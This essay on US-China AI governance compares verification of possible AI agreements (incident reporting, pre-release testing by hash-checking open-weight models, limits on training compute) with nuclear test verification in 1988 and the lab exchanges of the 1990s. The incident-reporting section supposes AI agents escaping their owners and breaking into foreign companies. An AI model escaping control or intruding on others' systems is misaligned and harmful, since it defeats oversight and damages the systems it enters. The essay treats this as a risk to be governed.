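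China wants the United Nations to lead international AI governance. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman again called for the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Many poorer countries would welcome more say over AI, and a forum where every country has a vote would also make it harder for Washington to set the rules.

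The Trump administration rejects that approach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The two governments therefore disagree about who should set the rules as well as what the rules should be. They could still hold direct talks, which both say they want.

China also objects strongly to the chip controls. On 1 December its Commerce Ministry said the new limits on remote computing were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and to interfere with cooperation between China and other countries, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Beijing has treated proposals for an AI slowdown as part of the same policy. It denounced Dario Amodei's plan, which included tighter chip controls, and has not proposed a slowdown plan of its own.

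### Reporting incidents

A promise to report incidents could rely on declarations. Each side would tell the other when its agents had escaped, which systems they had reached, how to recognise the agents and whether they were still running. These declarations would not require inspectors or reveal how a model works.

A government may break this promise by keeping quiet. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl in April 1986 before Moscow admitted the accident, and within months governments had written a convention on early notification. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company also leaves traces, so an owner who says nothing risks being caught. But a near miss inside a Chinese or American laboratory leaves no trace that the other country could see. The promise would therefore work best for incidents that cross a border, which are also the most likely to cause a crisis.

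A government that is told another country's AI agents acted without instructions can't tell from that statement alone whether it was an accident, because the other country would say the same thing if its spies had been caught. Sharing the agents' logs would make the claim easier to believe. The two sides could also agree in advance that a report is not an admission of hostile intent.

The AI channel is also useful only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages between technical staff would show whether the channel works, and staff may reply faster than ministers who are worried about looking weak.

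### Testing before release

Verifying a promise to test models requires declarations and some way to repeat the tests. This is fairly easy with open-weight models, because a verifier can compare hashes to check that it is testing the declared model. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one parameter in the model gives a completely different hash.

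1. The developer calculates the hash of its finished model and gives it to both governments.
2. Its own government's testers run an agreed set of tests and share the results.
3. The developer publishes the model.
4. The other government downloads it, checks that the hash matches, and runs the tests again.

A matching hash shows that the published model is the one the developer declared, and the repeated tests show whether the developer reported its results honestly. Neither check requires a laboratory visit. The Commerce Department's testing centre already did part of the last step without Beijing's help when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

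Closed models are harder to check than open ones. A foreign government can use the public service, but it gets the model with its safeguards on and cannot tell whether the company has changed it since the tests. A proper check would require access to the weights in a secure room, which American companies would resist because a leak could erase their lead. China might object that this difference favours the United States, since many of China's best models are open and the best American ones are closed.

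Sharing the tests is also risky, because a good set of questions about biological weapons reveals some of what the people who wrote it know. The two countries could exchange methods and less sensitive questions and keep the rest secret. That would be enough to find careless developers, but a determined government could still hide a dangerous model.

### Limiting large training runs

A government that secretly broke a limit on AI training might gain a large advantage, so the other side would want evidence from inspectors or from the chips themselves, rather than declarations alone.

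A training run at the Diffusion Rule's old threshold would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw about 40 megawatts. Satellites can spot a building that holds that many chips, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A developer could also split the work among smaller sites, or use a third as many chips for 300 days.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the record matched the fingerprints. They would not need to examine every chip. If a cheater uses a share *f* of the declared chips and inspectors pick *n* at random:

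chance of catching the cheater = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 3%. Checking 100 chips at random would detect this 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the country has declared all its chips and that the fingerprints are genuine. Neither is true today. Ordinary chips do not keep this kind of record, and China would distrust American software that produced it, just as the United States would distrust Huawei's. The gap between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of smuggled chips in China would be enough for more than 35 simultaneous hidden runs at the old threshold.

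The location tracking in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors find American chips, but not Chinese ones. Counting the chips that leave factories would be more complete but would need access to Huawei's suppliers as well as to TSMC. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of the computing time attempting practice problems.

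A limit on training is therefore the hardest of the three promises to check, and it would also do the most to slow a race. As a modest start, each country could declare its largest data centres and let the other compare the list with satellite images. This would expose some lies and give inspectors somewhere to begin, though it would not prove compliance.

### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

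The national laboratories have helped solve a verification problem with a rival before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate had still not approved it in the mid-1980s, partly because American officials suspected the Soviets of cheating.

The suspicion came from earthquake measurements. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula of this kind:

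magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan sat on hard, cold rock that carries shock waves well, so a bomb there shook distant instruments more than the same bomb would have in Nevada. The difference was roughly a third of a magnitude, enough to raise the estimated yield almost threefold. Anyone who used Nevada's constant could mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of more than 400.

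In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests from close up. American scientists, including staff from Los Alamos and Livermore, lowered a cable into a hole near the Soviet bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled outwards, and the scientists calculated the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. Soviet scientists measured the American test in Nevada. Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismic instruments, so they could compare the methods on the same event.

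The experiment was possible because Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted progress and their scientists had a narrow question to answer, since the treaty already set a numerical limit on yield. Each side had also exploded hundreds of bombs, so neither learned much about building one by measuring the other's yield. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that included on-site measurements, and the treaty came into force that December.

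### The Chinese exchanges of the 1990s

American laboratories also worked with China's nuclear weapons scientists. From the mid-1990s, staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met counterparts from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics and other institutes to discuss how to guard and count nuclear material and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In July 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material.

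Both governments had reasons to allow this. They were negotiating the test ban they signed in 1996, and the Soviet collapse had shown what could happen when a country lost track of its plutonium. The scientists kept to unclassified subjects, and each side benefited if the other's nuclear material was harder to steal.

The programme collapsed in 1999, after the Cox Report and the Wen Ho Lee case. The accusations were about stolen warhead designs, which were not part of the exchanges, but few officials in Washington wanted to defend visits by Chinese weapons scientists. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed in a narrower form, and a training centre the two governments had developed together opened in Beijing in 2016.

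### Could the laboratories do this for AI?

The laboratories could help most with testing. An American and a Chinese team could run the same unclassified questions on the same open-weight model and compare scores. As in 1988, both teams would be measuring the same thing, so any difference would show how their methods varied. They could then discuss how to tell whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. The NNSA gave Anthropic useful warning signs without revealing secrets, and a similar list might be safe to share with China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

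The comparison with 1988 fails in several other ways. Testers had a single yield to measure for each explosion, but they may miss an important ability among a model's thousands. The nuclear laboratories had designed the bombs they were measuring, whereas private companies build the frontier models and would have to agree to share them. Model weights, unlike bombs, can also be copied over the internet, and a visitor who took them would have the model itself, not just a measurement of it.

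The ban on Chinese visitors at the weapons laboratories is another obstacle, because its exception for talks on weapons proliferation may not cover AI. The scientists could meet elsewhere and could easily bring an open-weight model with them. But the way the exchanges of the 1990s ended suggests that a single spy scandal could stop this work, and a new spy scandal was under way in Washington by late 2026.

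### Do chip controls give Washington leverage?

Supporters of chip controls sometimes argue that China will agree to safety measures to get chips. This would work only if Beijing wanted the chips and believed that Washington would supply them in return.

Beijing's protests about remote access suggest that it wants the most advanced chips. It seems less interested in the H200, for which Bessent described a "paucity of orders". It is also unclear whether the United States would trade away its chip limits. KJZZ reports that Trump said in November he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Congress was preparing to write some of the limits into law, which would make it harder for a president to bargain with them.

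The H20 deal of 2025 shows that Beijing will bargain over chips, but the United States asked for magnets and got no safety commitment.

The record also does not support the opposite claim, that the controls prevent agreement. The Geneva talks and the Lima statement both came after the first big controls of 2022. The rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and they still discussed AI. Beijing does sometimes break off security talks over another dispute, but it has not done so over chips. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

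All the agreements so far have required little sacrifice from either country, though. A limit on training would require China to stay permanently behind the United States unless it came with some relief from export controls. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If Chinese leaders see it the same way, they have little reason to accept such limits. The controls also make limits on training harder to verify, because they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips.

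Washington could test on a small scale whether access to American chips gives it leverage. BIS could approve some requests to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, on condition that the data centre records its training runs and lets inspectors check the records. If Chinese companies accepted, the United States would learn more about what they were training, and both governments would get some practice at monitoring. If they refused and bought Huawei chips instead, that would be good evidence that access to American chips gives less leverage than its supporters think. Trump and Xi have an early chance to discuss the idea at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
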